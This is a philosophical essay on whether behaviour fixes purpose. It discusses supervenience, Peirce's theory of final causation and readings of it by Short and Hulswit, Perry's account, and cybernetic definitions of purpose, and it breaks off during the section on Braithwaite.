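# Does an Agent's Behaviour Fix Its Purpose? Supervenience, Peirce and the Attribution of Goals

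## What it means for purpose to be fixed by behaviour

To act for a purpose is to act for the sake of some kind of result. A cook stirs the pot so that the sauce will not burn, and a dog digs to recover a bone it buried. People attribute purposes to one another mostly by watching what others do, but philosophers disagree about how far behaviour determines purpose. Some hold that an agent's behaviour, taken in full, fixes its purposes, so that two agents who behaved alike in every respect would have the same purposes. Others hold that purpose also depends on what goes on inside the agent, how the agent came to be the way it is, or how an interpreter makes best sense of it.

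Ruth and Tom are neighbours who work in the same office. Every morning at twenty past seven, they each walk to the station and board the same train. Ruth walks there to catch the train, while Tom walks for the exercise and would be just as happy to take the bus to work, which stops outside their doors and again at the station. Their mornings match for years, until the trains stop running. Ruth then takes the bus from her door, while Tom still walks to the station and gets on the bus there.

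They began to behave differently only when the trains stopped, yet it seems natural to say that their purposes had differed all along. The puzzle is what that difference consisted in during the years when nothing they did showed it.

### Supervenience

Philosophers call the relation at issue supervenience. One family of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. Her copy must have the same weight and arrangement of colours as the original, because those properties supervene on the molecules. But the copy is a forgery and will sell for less at auction, so authorship and price do not supervene on the molecules. The question here is whether purpose supervenes on behaviour, or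 whether two agents could behave identically and still differ in purpose, as the two paintings differ in authorship.

As a formula, the claim that purpose supervenes on behaviour is this:

if B(x) = B(y), then P(x) = P(y)

Here x and y are any two possible agents, B(x) is the full description of x's behaviour, and P(x) is the set of purposes for which x acts. Equivalently, agents with different purposes must differ somewhere in their behaviour. The converse is false, because two people can share a purpose and pursue it quite differently. The formula means that some rule assigns one set of purposes to each complete description of behaviour, but it does not specify the rule. One pair of agents with the same B and different P would refute the formula, though no number of pairs that fit it would prove it.

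The word "possible" matters because probably no two people have ever matched in every outward movement from birth to death. A claim about actual people alone would then be true only because there were no matching pairs to contradict it. The philosophical claim is that a matching pair could not differ in purpose, and "could not" can be meant more or less strongly. By a law of physics, metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity, but that link could have failed if the laws of nature could have been different. Someone might think the same about purpose and behaviour. Rejecting an imaginary pair of agents because physics forbids them defends only the weaker claim, that behaviour fixes purpose given the laws we have.

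Donald Davidson brought the term "supervenience" into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that no two events could be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. Those physical respects include what happens in the brain as well as outward behaviour, so one can accept Davidson's claim and still think that two agents could behave alike for different purposes.

Supervenience is also weaker than it may sound. The formula could be true even if nobody who uses the word "purpose" means anything about behaviour by it, so it doesn't define purpose. Everyone agrees that if purposes reduced to behaviour, they would supervene on it, but if reduction requires identity, purposes could supervene on behaviour without reducing to it. Supervenience does not even guarantee that behaviour makes purposes what they are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that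 the area of a circle and the length of its radius supervene on each other, and they can hardly each be the source of the other. A property that nothing could possibly have also supervenes on everything, because no two things ever differ in it. If purposes were impossible, they would therefore supervene on behaviour, and on hair colour too. So anyone who says that behaviour fixes purpose needs to explain why the formula holds, as well as state it. Simon Blackburn, whom the same encyclopedia quotes, thought the reason was usually the only interesting part.

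### Four candidate bases

The claim is only as definite as its base, the B in the formula. Four candidates come up again and again:

- actual behaviour: everything an agent outwardly does over its life;
- dispositional behaviour: actual behaviour together with what the agent would do in every circumstance it never meets;
- behaviour plus inner organisation: the same, with the states and mechanisms inside the agent that produce what it does;
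- behaviour plus history: the same again, but with the agent's past in place of its insides, for instance the learning, design or evolution that gave it its dispositions.

The case of Ruth and Tom does not yet refute the claim about actual behaviour, because they did eventually behave differently. Suppose instead that the trains never stop running. Ruth and Tom commute until they retire, nobody ever asks them why they walk, and (with some licence) the rest of their lives match as well. Tom still walks for the exercise and Ruth to catch the train. Their actual behaviour is the same but their purposes differ, so purpose does not supervene on actual behaviour.

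If purposes can differ only when an outward difference eventually appears, then Ruth and Tom, who had different purposes in the first story, would have had the same one in the second, though the years of walking were identical in both. What Ruth was walking for in her thirties would then depend on whether the railway closed in her fifties, which is hard to believe.

Ruth and Tom are not a counterexample to the formula if the base is dispositional behaviour. Even where the trains never stop, Ruth would have taken the bus from her door if they had, and Tom would have walked. They would probably also have answered differently if someone had asked. So they differ in dispositional behaviour as well as in purpose. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon used the same kind of test in 2016, in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells. Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and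 delicious. If she would have eaten it even without the taste, but not without the health benefit, then health was her reason and taste was merely a reason she could have had.

None of this proves that dispositional behaviour fixes purpose, but it does make the claim harder to deny. A critic must describe two agents with all the same dispositions but different internal workings or histories, and then persuade us that their purposes differ.

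One reason to include more than behaviour in the base is that an agent's purpose may depend on which desire caused the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, Larry goes to the barber for a haircut, though he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes the barber can supply. On Davidson's view, the haircut is his purpose because the desire for it, not the desire for soda, caused him to go, so the deciding fact is inside Larry. The argument for including history uses an analogy with money. A perfect counterfeit dollar has the same ink in the same places as a real one, but it is still counterfeit because of who printed it. Whether purposes are like dollars in this respect is disputed.

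Adding facts to the base weakens the claim that the base fixes purpose. If dispositional behaviour fixes purpose, then so does dispositional behaviour together with anything else, such as inner organisation, because agents alike in both are alike in dispositions. A philosopher who thinks that dispositions suffice can therefore grant that agents have an inner organisation and that it produces their behaviour. She denies only that two agents with exactly the same dispositions could differ in purpose because they differ in inner organisation.

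### The trouble with the word "action"

The word "action" usually already implies a purpose, so framing the question as whether two agents could perform the same actions for different purposes can mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins its entry on action by defining it as purposive behaviour, which is close to standard usage in the field. A woman acts when she raises her arm to reach a book, but not when someone else lifts her wrist and her arm goes up in the same way. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of the arm. Davidson answered that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description".

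If B(x) lists actions in this sense, the base already includes purposes. "Walking to catch a train" and "walking for exercise" count as two different actions, so the formula is true whatever purposes turn out to be. It then means only that there is no difference in purpose without a difference in purpose. For the claim to have any content, the description of behaviour must leave purposes out.

Describing behaviour without mentioning purposes is hard, because many ordinary verbs imply them. "Searching", "hiding", "fleeing" and "waving" all tell us what somebody is trying to do. A person who moves her head may be agreeing with you or shaking an insect off her ear. *Critique of an Argument for the Reality of Purpose* (Frederick, 2012) gives a longer example, in which the same events on a field have two explanations. One is that two teams are playing American football. The other is that two groups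 of students in colourful costumes have met in a cow pasture, where they repeat the same routine. Each group holds a short discussion and lines up facing the other. After a silence, someone on each side yells out an opinion, a fight starts, and people in striped shirts break it up.

Frederick notes that the football explanation does better once we include what the students later say about the afternoon. But what they say is also behaviour. So his case, like the walks to the station, shows that a stretch of movement can fit two purposes. It leaves open whether the students' behaviour as a whole could fit two purposes as well.

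Even "walks to the station" is slightly suspect, since "to" can mark a destination or an aim. A neutral description would say that Ruth leaves her house, passes along certain streets and arrives at the station. It should not specify the exact path of every limb, because Tom's legs are longer than Ruth's and hardly any two agents would match by that standard. It can mention results as long as it does not mark any of them as the one the agent was after. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, which lights the room, which alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. A neutral description includes all three results but does not say that he was trying to light the room and not to alert the burglar. Similarly, each morning's walk gets both Ruth and Tom to the train and exercises their legs.

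### Fixing a purpose and finding it out

What makes it the case that an agent has a purpose is one question, and how anybody could tell is another. Frederick gives the everyday example of a man who sees a woman waving to him when she is in fact shooing away a bug. He has misread her, and her purpose is unaffected. People can be wrong about themselves as well: Frederick cites psychological work on how badly people identify the influences on their own actions. (He goes further and argues that we could conceivably be mistaken in thinking that anyone acts for a purpose at all.)

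So dispositional behaviour might fix an agent's purpose even if observers did not know what it was. Dispositions cover endless circumstances, and an observer sees only a few of them. Before the trains stopped, Ruth's neighbours could have watched her walk every morning for years without learning why, because they would have needed to know what she would do once the trains stopped.

Behaviour can also be good evidence for a purpose without fixing it. A shopkeeper can usually recognise a real banknote by looking at it, even though its origin is what makes it real. If purposes depended on inner causes or history, watching people might still be an excellent way to learn their purposes, because in our world particular inner causes and histories tend to go with particular behaviour. A long record of successful guesses about other people's goals therefore does little to support the supervenience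 claim, since we would expect such a record on nearly every view.

Attributing a goal to something can be useful even if the attribution isn't true. Biologists often attribute goals to things that nobody supposes to be thinking, and *Goal attributions in biology* asks whether such statements are literally true, an anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic. Someone may predict a chess program very well by asking what it wants, but that success alone does not show that it wants anything. Some philosophers think that having a purpose is just being best understood as having one. This would closely connect the usefulness of an attribution to its truth, but they have to argue for it.

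### Purpose, function and conscious intention

Purpose is often confused with function and with goal-directedness. The function of a thing is what it is for, and a thing can have a function without acting for any purpose of its own. A knife isn't trying to do anything, but, as Tugby notes in *Teleology* (2024), it has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Tugby also warns against treating these terms as interchangeable. He is inclined to count a thermostat as a goal-directed system, but he does not think that scientists who use such language mean that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. In other writing, "goal" and "purpose" are often synonyms.

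A cat stalking a bird is a clear example of purpose. It creeps, waits, and goes round a bush when the bird hops behind it, all to catch the bird. This fits the account of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who took a purpose to be a general kind of result that an agent reaches by varying means. On this account, the cat can have a purpose without telling itself what it is doing.

A woman who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Friday has a conscious intention. She is aware of it, could put it into words, and has it before she acts on it. Plenty of purposive behaviour happens without a conscious intention. After ten years, Ruth very likely thinks about something else the whole way to the station, but she is still walking there to catch the train. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that not every standard philosophical model for explaining actions fits every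 case, and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action.

Mixing up the three makes the supervenience claim look easier to refute than it is. Many philosophers think that biological functions depend on history. If they are right, two organs could work in the same way and differ in function, but it would not follow that two agents could behave in the same way and differ in purpose. Likewise, two people can make the same movements while thinking different thoughts. Whether their purposes differ depends on whether those thoughts have anything to do with what they are after.

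## Peirce: a constant result reached by varying means

Peirce set out his account of purpose in a few pages of *Natural Classes* (1902), within a long discussion of how to classify the sciences. He held that a class of things is natural, or real, when its members exist because of a common final cause, by which he meant a general kind of result that helps to explain why results of that kind come about. Lamps form such a class, since people make them in order to have light. To explain what unites the class, he had to explain what a purpose is.

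### Purpose as an operative desire

In a manuscript passage transcribed in FromThePage's *Logic II*, Peirce calls a purpose "an operative desire", meaning a desire at work in what someone does. He immediately adds that a desire is always general, because people want some kind of thing or event. Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology: A Peircean Critique of Ernst Mayr's Theory*, borrows Peirce's example of someone who wants an apple pie of a certain sort but no particular pie.

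Peirce allowed one exception to the generality of desire. The will always acts on an individual object on an individual occasion, and it can become strong enough to override that generality. A mother looking for her lost son will not accept another boy of the same age. But even her purpose is general in a way, because many different events would count as finding him.

Desires become more specific as people pursue them. Someone who wants cheap light notices that it could come from burning something, from electricity or from phosphorescence. He settles on electricity, and must then choose between incandescent and arc lamps. Desires are also vague. Two men who both want an economical lamp may burn different oils because they live near different suppliers. Desires compete, too. Peirce remarks that a brighter lamp might suit his eyes better but would cost more and be worse for his lungs, so he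 compromises. Several desires shape his choice of lamp, and someone who saw only the lamp could not tell how much each desire had influenced the choice.

### The shot at the eagle

Peirce thought that a purpose was only the most familiar kind of final cause, and he defined final causation without mentioning desire. In final causation, a result of a certain general description comes about, whatever the particular route, so the same general result may come about in one way today and another tomorrow. In efficient causation, by contrast, one event compels another in the ordinary way. The particular state of things at a given moment compels the next change in detail, and the general character of the eventual result has no bearing on it.

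In *Natural Classes*, Peirce gives the example of shooting at an eagle in flight. He aims a little ahead of the bird to allow for the distance it will cover before the bullet arrives. Until he fires, final causation is at work, because the result he wants explains where he points the rifle. If the eagle had been flying faster, he would have aimed further ahead. Once the bullet leaves the barrel, only efficient causation is at work, so if the eagle swoops aside, the bullet stays on the same path and misses.

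In *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, T. L. Short (2007) distinguishes processes whose steps vary while the type of result stays constant from processes that follow a constant rule from step to step while the result varies. A single shot at one eagle cannot reveal either pattern, because it consists of one set of steps and one result. To tell the two patterns apart, an observer must compare several shots or know what the hunter would have done if the bird had flown differently.

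Hulswit points out that, for Peirce, a general possibility guides the hunter's shot, and this possibility may or may not come true. The final cause is therefore not a future event that causes the present. If the eagle escapes, its death never happens and cannot have caused anything, but the hunter was still aiming to hit it. A final cause also cannot do anything by itself. Peirce compares final causation without efficient causation to a court without a sheriff. The hunter's purpose can affect the eagle only through physical means such as a finger, a trigger and gunpowder.

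### Equal weights, different purposes

Peirce also describes outwardly similar things that people made for different purposes. The archaeologist Flinders Petrie dug up 158 balance weights at Naucratis, a trading town in ancient Egypt. Their unit was the ket, and for 144 of them Petrie calculated the weight of ket each maker intended. His results ranged from about 137 to 152 troy grains. Peirce thought this range far too wide for a single standard, since people used such small weights for costly goods. He proposed, as a rough guess, that 36 of the weights were meant for a ket of 139.2 grains, 25 for 142.2, 26 for 144.7, 23 for 146.95 and 34 for 149.7, and that half of all the weights fell within five-eighths of a grain of their standard.

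On these figures the groups overlap. If a weight has a ket of 143.5 grains, there is about a 55 per cent chance that its maker was aiming at 144.7, and nearly all the remaining probability is on 142.2. Examining the stone itself would not show which value the maker intended. Peirce concludes that we may know what proportion of such objects had each purpose and still, without further information, be unable to say which object had which purpose.

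A stone weight gets its function from its maker and does not act for anything itself, so this is not yet a case of two agents who behave alike for different purposes. But the two makers would have acted differently if they had had a more sensitive balance. The man aiming at 142.2 grains would have ground a little more off his stone, and the man aiming at 144.7 would have stopped sooner. Peirce does not go on to compare the makers, but they differ in the same way as Ruth and Tom, the commuters who walk to the station every morning for different reasons. In both cases, the difference lies in what they would have done in circumstances that never came about.

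### The untested diamond

Peirce changed his mind about the reality of facts about what would have happened, and the change determines whether, on his view, actual behaviour could be enough to fix a purpose.

The question arose from Peirce's pragmatism, a doctrine about meaning. Kilpinen's *Pragmatism as a Philosophy of Action* opens with a 1912 passage in which Peirce explained that he had taken the name from a Greek word for behaviour. He meant that the only real significance of a general term is the general behaviour it implies. To understand the word "hard", then, we should ask what we could expect of a hard thing if we did something to it. For example, we could expect that most substances would not scratch it.

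In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, without anything ever pressing on it. He asked whether the diamond was hard, and answered that this was a question about how to arrange our language, not about fact. On his view, we could even say without error that all hard bodies are soft until something touches them, and become harder as the pressure increases.

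By 1905 he thought this was a serious mistake. In *Issues of Pragmaticism* he returned to the diamond and argued that it had been hard all along. It had never been tested by scratching, but that was an accident and could not take away its hardness. The stone was a crystal of carbon with the other properties of diamonds, and a general law connects hardness with those properties. So it is a fact about the stone that it would have resisted a scratch. Semioticon (2023) traces the change to a difficulty with the early doctrine, which explained a concept by particular effects. It quotes another passage from 1905, in which Peirce insists that his maxim is about general kinds of experimental phenomena, never single experiments, and says that what is conditionally true of the future can hardly be singular.

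Peirce's example concerns a stone, but the reasoning carries over to purposes. Suppose the trains never stop running, so that Ruth and Tom both walk to the station until they retire and their behaviour never differs. On the 1878 view, whether Ruth had been walking to catch the train would be a matter of how we choose to talk. We could even say that neither of them had any particular purpose until the railway closed, just as we could say that hard things are soft until touched. On the 1905 view, there is a fact about each one's purpose throughout those years, because Ruth would have taken the bus from her door if the trains had stopped and Tom would not. This rules out actual behaviour as the supervenience base for purposes.

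The same goes for habits, which were central to Peirce's account of conduct. Even in 1878 he wrote that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act, including in very unlikely circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with what he said about the diamond in the same paper. Kilpinen stresses that a habit, for Peirce, is more than the mechanical repetition of past actions. It is open to some self-control, and a single action is one instance of it. Ruth's habit therefore includes both her long series of walks and what she would do on a morning when there were no trains.

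Peirce defined purposive tendencies in the same conditional way. He wrote in 1902 that a tendency to an end means that a certain result will come about, or at least come closer, and that if something blocks one line of mechanical causation, an independent line will, within limits, lead to the same result (quoted by Hulswit from Peirce's mathematical papers). An agent that always succeeds at the first attempt can therefore satisfy the definition without ever changing its route.

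Peirce also thought, however, that purposes develop while people pursue them, which in 1892 he called developmental teleology. Hulswit's example is somebody who sets out to write a paper about Peirce's notion of purpose and ends up writing one about efficient causation. An obstacle might therefore change an agent's purpose instead of revealing it. Tom may have walked to catch the train, and started walking for exercise only when the trains stopped. A scratch test can go wrong in a similar way if it hardens the surface. So we cannot infer an agent's present purpose from what it would do after just any imaginable change. We need to know what it would do if its purpose stayed the same, and that condition already mentions the purpose we were trying to explain.

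### More than a pattern in behaviour

Santaella collects several passages in which Peirce sounds close to behaviourism. In one he calls mind "essentially an external phenomenon" and says that feeling is only the inward aspect of things. In another, a microscopist watches a tiny creature to see whether its motions show any purpose. If they do, Peirce says, there is mind there. The microscopist doesn't need to know what the creature experiences, or whether it experiences anything.

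But Peirce also wrote, in a passage that Santaella quotes, that purpose is the conscious modification of final causation. He thought psychologists should study final causation in general, which consciousness only occasionally accompanies. Taken strictly, this allows two agents to behave alike in all circumstances and pursue the same kind of result, though only one is conscious. Both would have the same final cause, but only the conscious one would have what Peirce here calls a purpose. For purpose in this sense to supervene on behaviour, consciousness would have to supervene on it too, and Peirce regarded consciousness as inward.

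Short thinks Peirce was wrong that the word "purpose" implies consciousness. A driver can brake on purpose while thinking about something else, and people mean it literally when they say that eyes are for seeing. The correction is reasonable, and if purpose doesn't require consciousness, Peirce's remark doesn't undermine the supervenience claim.

It is harder to accommodate the idea that a final cause explains something. In *Natural Classes* Peirce observes that every class has a defining idea, but that only in some classes does the idea help to bring the members into existence. Any collection of objects fits some description, and any stretch of behaviour likewise has many kinds of result and can be described as heading towards one of them. For Peirce, a kind of result is a final cause only if it helps to explain why the behaviour occurs. Short requires this too, partly because a pattern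 alone would let in too many goals. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite faced that problem when he defined a goal as a constant end reached by varying means.

Short compares a compass needle that moves when someone switches on a nearby current with a bear that tears up a log and eats the grubs. In both cases, the observer proposes a cause, and further observations can count against it. The needle should swing back when the current stops. If the bear keeps tearing up logs and leaving the grubs uneaten, perhaps it was not looking for grubs. Short argues that the cause is more than the pattern, because it implies that the pattern will persist and that other things will also happen.

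Someone who thinks dispositions fix purpose can accept much of this, because she already includes everything the bear would do in the base, and "the pattern will persist" is a claim about what it would do. The two sides disagree only if the same complete set of dispositions could have different explanations, one that involves the kind of result and one that does not. Short's account implies that it could.

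### Trial, failure and selection

Short counts a type of outcome as a purpose if some agent acts for its sake, or if selection has favoured something as a means to it. Short rejects two weaker definitions because they include too much. The first requires only that the type explain why outcomes of that type occur. Gas released into a box spreads out because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are spread-out ones, so the type of outcome explains the result, but nobody would say that the gas has a purpose. The second definition adds that the type must explain the outcome through selection, meaning that things last or recur because they are of that type. In some chemical systems, a chance fluctuation produces an organised structure that lasts because it is of a kind that sustains itself. This fits the second definition, but we don't speak of purpose here either, and the structure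 is not a means to anything else.

Hearts and lenses fall under the second part. Natural selection kept them because of the type of effect they have, but a heart beats mechanically and does not act for anything. In the terms used here, it has a function. Agency begins when selection happens within a single life. Some animals have mechanisms that vary their behaviour more or less at random until a certain type of outcome occurs, then reduce the variation. The animal may continue doing what worked, repeat it on similar occasions, or stop for a while. Each of these selects behaviour for its type of result, and Short calls that type of result the purpose for which the animal acts.

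In another of Short's examples, a bear smells rotting wood and claws at the log because that smell has tended to go with grubs. If it finds none, it may wander at random, which improves its chances of finding food elsewhere. The bear's behaviour is purposeful because it would vary if it failed, even if the bear finds grubs in the first log every morning and so looks as mechanical as a heart. Short's mark of purpose is therefore partly dispositional, like Peirce's definition of a tendency to an end.

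Short denies that a heat-seeking missile or a thermostat has a final cause, and he believes that Peirce would have agreed. The eagle example alone might suggest that the missile acts for a purpose, since unlike the rifle bullet it swerves when its target does. A thermostat also does different things in different conditions, and we might say it does them to keep a room warm. But the responses of both devices vary because their construction ties each input to an output. The thermostat has no process that produces several responses, some of them by chance, and keeps the one that warms the room.

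In a footnote, Short calls a chess program that learns from its own random trials a good example of final causation as Peirce conceived it, because the program keeps some ways of playing for the type of result they lead to. He still does not think that the program acts for a purpose in the ordinary sense. For that, he requires the way of acting to have been selected for the same type of effect that it selects for, either in the evolution of the agent's species or by the agent itself. An artefact that somebody designed to select for a type of outcome does not qualify.

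Short's exclusion of the thermostat is better supported than his exclusion of the chess program from ordinary purpose. He excludes the thermostat because it does not choose among chance variations. This principle is demanding, since the hunter who aims ahead of the eagle is not obviously choosing among them either. To count the hunter as purposeful, Short must point to what he would do after a miss, or to the trials by which he learned to shoot. Short says of the chess program only that we are disinclined to say that such artefacts act purposefully, and he sets aside the question of why. If the reason is just how people talk, the verdict would no longer hold once they talked differently.

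Both requirements make purpose depend on more than outward dispositions. Suppose a second chess program works from an enormous table that lists, for every possible run of games and chance events, the move that the learning program would make. Suppose also that the table arose by a fluke and nobody compiled it with winning in mind. The two programs would play identically in every circumstance. Short's account seems to give only the learning program a final cause, since only that program keeps moves because of the results they bring. Whether the difference in origin also matters depends on whether one accepts Short's further condition for ordinary purpose. It would matter on the views of function that Larry Wright and others based on past selection.

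### Disputes among Peirce's readers

Writing in 1996, Hulswit objects to the line that Short's earlier articles draw between purposive processes and "completely mechanical" ones. Peirce believed in synechism, the principle that one should look for continuity before accepting any ultimate division, and he wrote that all phenomena mix freedom with constraint. Hulswit concludes that every event involves final causation, efficient causation and chance, and that a mechanical process is one with a negligible degree of finality. He has good support in Peirce, who said that the relation of a law to the events it governs is final causation, and that one might even think of gravity as a final cause, since it destines things to approach the centre of the earth.

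In his 2007 book, Short admits that Peirce wrote such things but answers that Peirce had defined final causation too broadly. A law's control over a falling stone involves no variation of means, so by Peirce's own description it should not count as final causation. Short also describes the mechanical and the purposive as two aspects of the same process, which removes some of the dualism that troubled Hulswit. Hulswit's reading is more faithful to what Peirce believed in 1902, but it is less useful as an account of purpose, because if falling stones have final causes, then having one does little to distinguish a hunter from his bullet.

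The two readings also differ over behavioural twins, agents with the same dispositions but different internal workings or histories. For Hulswit, the signs of final causation are that a process can reach its end state by different routes and that it is irreversible. Twins would presumably share both features, and so share their final causes. On Short's reading, twins can have different final causes because he requires selection.

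Helmut Pape, another Peirce scholar, also gives final causation a wider reach than Short does. Santaella cites with approval his claim that final causation is the key to the unity of Peirce's philosophy and that every sign process requires it. Pape drew on a manuscript in which Peirce arranges cases by degree, from mechanical action through quasi-purposeful action to fully intelligent systems. Short has praised an earlier study by Pape for putting the theory of signs in its teleological setting, but he thinks it goes too far in extending the theory to the cosmos. Still, they agree on how mechanical action differs from final causation. In mechanical action, Pape writes, each initial configuration leads to the final state in exactly one way, so it makes no sense to speak of an end that had to be reached by various routes. They differ over how little variation is enough for final causation.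 If finality comes in degrees, as Pape's examples suggest, whether a thermostat has a final cause may not have a yes-or-no answer.

Gabriele Gava compares Peirce with Kant, who thought that we cannot help using the idea of an end when we study some natural objects, but that we have no right to say the end is really there. In *The Purposefulness in our Thought*, Gava (2008) argues that Peirce also began with the orientation of our own thinking towards ends and extended it to nature by analogy. Unlike Kant, Peirce treated this extension as a hypothesis, which needs empirical evidence and which inquiry might eventually show to be true. Gava therefore separates the use of purposive concepts in studying the world from the question whether the purposes are real. On his reading, Peirce did not think that a thing has a purpose whenever it helps us to think of it that way, and an attribution that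 guides research very well could still be false.

### Which supervenience claim Peirce could accept

Peirce never discussed supervenience, but his commitments, at least after 1905, do not support the claim that actual behaviour fixes purpose.

Peirce's pragmatism appears to support the claim about dispositional behaviour, but his maxim excludes only differences in purpose that no possible inquiry could detect. If the meaning of "Tom walks for the exercise" lies in the conduct it implies, then a difference between two agents' purposes that would never, in any circumstances, affect their conduct looks merely verbal. But pragmatism leaves open whose conduct counts. Calling a diamond hard has implications for anyone who might test it, by whatever method. Calling the learning program purposive has implications for an engineer who opens it up, since she should expect to find trials and a record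 of what worked, and in the other program she would find a table. Those are general kinds of experimental phenomena too, so the maxim does not exclude a difference in purpose between twins with different insides.

The maxim also fails to supply the purpose-free description of behaviour that the supervenience claim needs. Gava notes that Peirce preferred "pragmatism" to "practicalism" because Kant's word *pragmatisch* implied a relation to some definite human purpose. The conduct in which Peirce located meaning was therefore already purposive.

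Peirce's insistence that a final cause must explain its results also leaves a gap between dispositions and purpose. Dispositions would be enough to fix an agent's purpose if an agent could have the full set of them, including all the ways of recovering from failure, only when the kind of result explained its behaviour. That may well be true of the animals we meet, but Peirce gave no argument that it must be true of every possible agent. His texts support the weaker claim that two agents cannot differ in purpose without differing either in what they would do or in what explains why they would do it.

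## The view that purpose is a pattern in behaviour

The most direct explanation of why behaviour would fix purpose is that a purpose is a pattern in behaviour. On this view, a woodpecker is hunting for grubs if its movements keep leading it to grubs, wherever it starts and whatever gets in its way. What the bird thinks and how its ancestors evolved make no difference. Peirce held that a purpose must also explain the behaviour. Defenders of the pattern view either reject this requirement or think the pattern meets it.

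### The case for the view

Anyone can observe such a pattern and test for it by putting an obstacle in the way. If a woodpecker finds no grubs in one trunk, it tries another, and people who disagree about what birds feel can agree about that. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau eventually rejects the view, but he grants that it promises to avoid the old worries that talk of purpose reads human thoughts into animals and requires a future event to cause a present one. On this view, the bird's movements have ordinary causes, and calling them goal-directed describes their pattern.

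The same pattern appears in people and machines. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1950 example from the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver.

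The pattern also doesn't depend on where the machine came from. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that defenders of this view treat goal-directedness as a property that a system has here and now, so a homing missile that came together by accident could still be goal-directed. A designer's intentions don't determine the goal either, because a weapon might reliably seek out innocent people although its designer meant it to do something else. Explaining the missile's goal by the designer's intention would also only explain one purpose by another.

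If this view is right, purpose supervenes on dispositional behaviour, because two agents who would do the same things in every circumstance share all their patterns of behaviour, and therefore all their purposes. But it is difficult to say which patterns count as purposes.

### Perry: a constant result is not enough

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry wanted to study purpose as an objective phenomenon. He began with mere tendencies. A ball that is slowing down tends to come to rest, but rest is only one of the states it passes through, and we single it out because we find it remarkable. The ball doesn't move for the sake of stopping any more than it moves for the sake of some moment just before it stops.

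Living things also respond to disturbances in ways that offset them. Perry's formula for this is

E + R = C

where E is what the environment does, R is the response, and C is a result that stays constant while E and R vary. If a cold wind takes three degrees of warmth out of a house, the thermostat and furnace put three degrees back. A hungry animal searches harder as food runs short. When an animal chases its prey, its first few steps offset nothing, but the chase as a whole matches the flight as a whole and ends in a meal. A homing missile fits the formula too, since it answers each swerve of the target with a turn of its own.

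Perry denied that this was enough for purpose. In all these cases the response depends on the stimulus. The thermostat turns on the furnace because the room has cooled, and the warmth that follows plays no part in turning it on. Perry thought that for an agent to act because of a result, the result must be the independent variable, meaning that the agent acts when acting would bring about that result and not otherwise. He therefore classed thermostats and animal instincts as automatic. He admitted that using the language of purpose for them would not be nonsense, but he thought it more convenient to keep that language for adjustments that the agent can modify.

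Perry's distinction can show up in behaviour, though. If someone rewired the house so that the furnace switch started an air conditioner, the thermostat would keep closing the switch as the room got colder, but a person who was pressing it to get warm would soon stop. The two act alike only while the usual means work. So Perry's argument is a reason for defenders of the pattern view to consider more circumstances, but they still need not look inside the agent.

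### Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow: purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were more willing than Perry to say that machines have purposes. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Cybernetics, the field that grew out of this work, studied control and communication in animals and machines together.

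They proposed to study an object through its output, the changes it makes in its surroundings, and through how that output relates to its input, the outside events that affect it. They left out the object's inner structure. An agent's dispositional behaviour is how its output would relate to every possible input.

They then divided behaviour step by step. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They divided purposeful behaviour by whether it involves feedback, and feedback behaviour by whether it is predictive.

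They used "feedback" to mean negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. A homing torpedo that is pointing too far left turns right, and stops turning when it is on course. If it turns too sharply, it overshoots, overcorrects, and may swing more and more widely until it misses. They noticed a similar problem in some patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings further and further as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

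Foraging animals fall into several of these classes. A bloodhound following a trail uses feedback but makes no predictions, because the smell gives it only spatial information. A cat that runs towards where a mouse will be makes a first-order prediction. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because he has to predict the stone's path as well as the target's. A target-seeking torpedo also counts as purposeful, but a clock does not, because it has no particular final condition to reach, and neither does a gun, because someone can fire it at random.

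Some of what they said does not fit this scheme well. They thought that all purposeful behaviour might be said to need negative feedback, yet they had a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. One example is a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for the frog's eyes to guide. They could reply that the frog needs a signal from the fly before it strikes. The strike would then resemble Peirce's shot at the eagle, in which the hunter can adjust his aim only until he fires.

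They also called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. When we lift a glass, they said, we select the purpose and our muscles do the rest. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex can make an arm move without setting off any purpose. This is surprising in a paper that sets inner structure aside, because it suggests that whether the same movement has a purpose could depend on what happened in the brain. But the two movements would probably differ in other circumstances. If someone moved the glass, only the person reaching for it would follow it.

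### Braithwaite and Nagel: plasticity and persistence

Later definitions did without the engineering. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), considered an agent in a given state together with a kind of result, Γ. Some sets of circumstances would lead from that state to Γ and others would not. He called the class of those that would the variancy. As a formula:

V = {f : an agent in this state, in circumstances f, reaches Γ}

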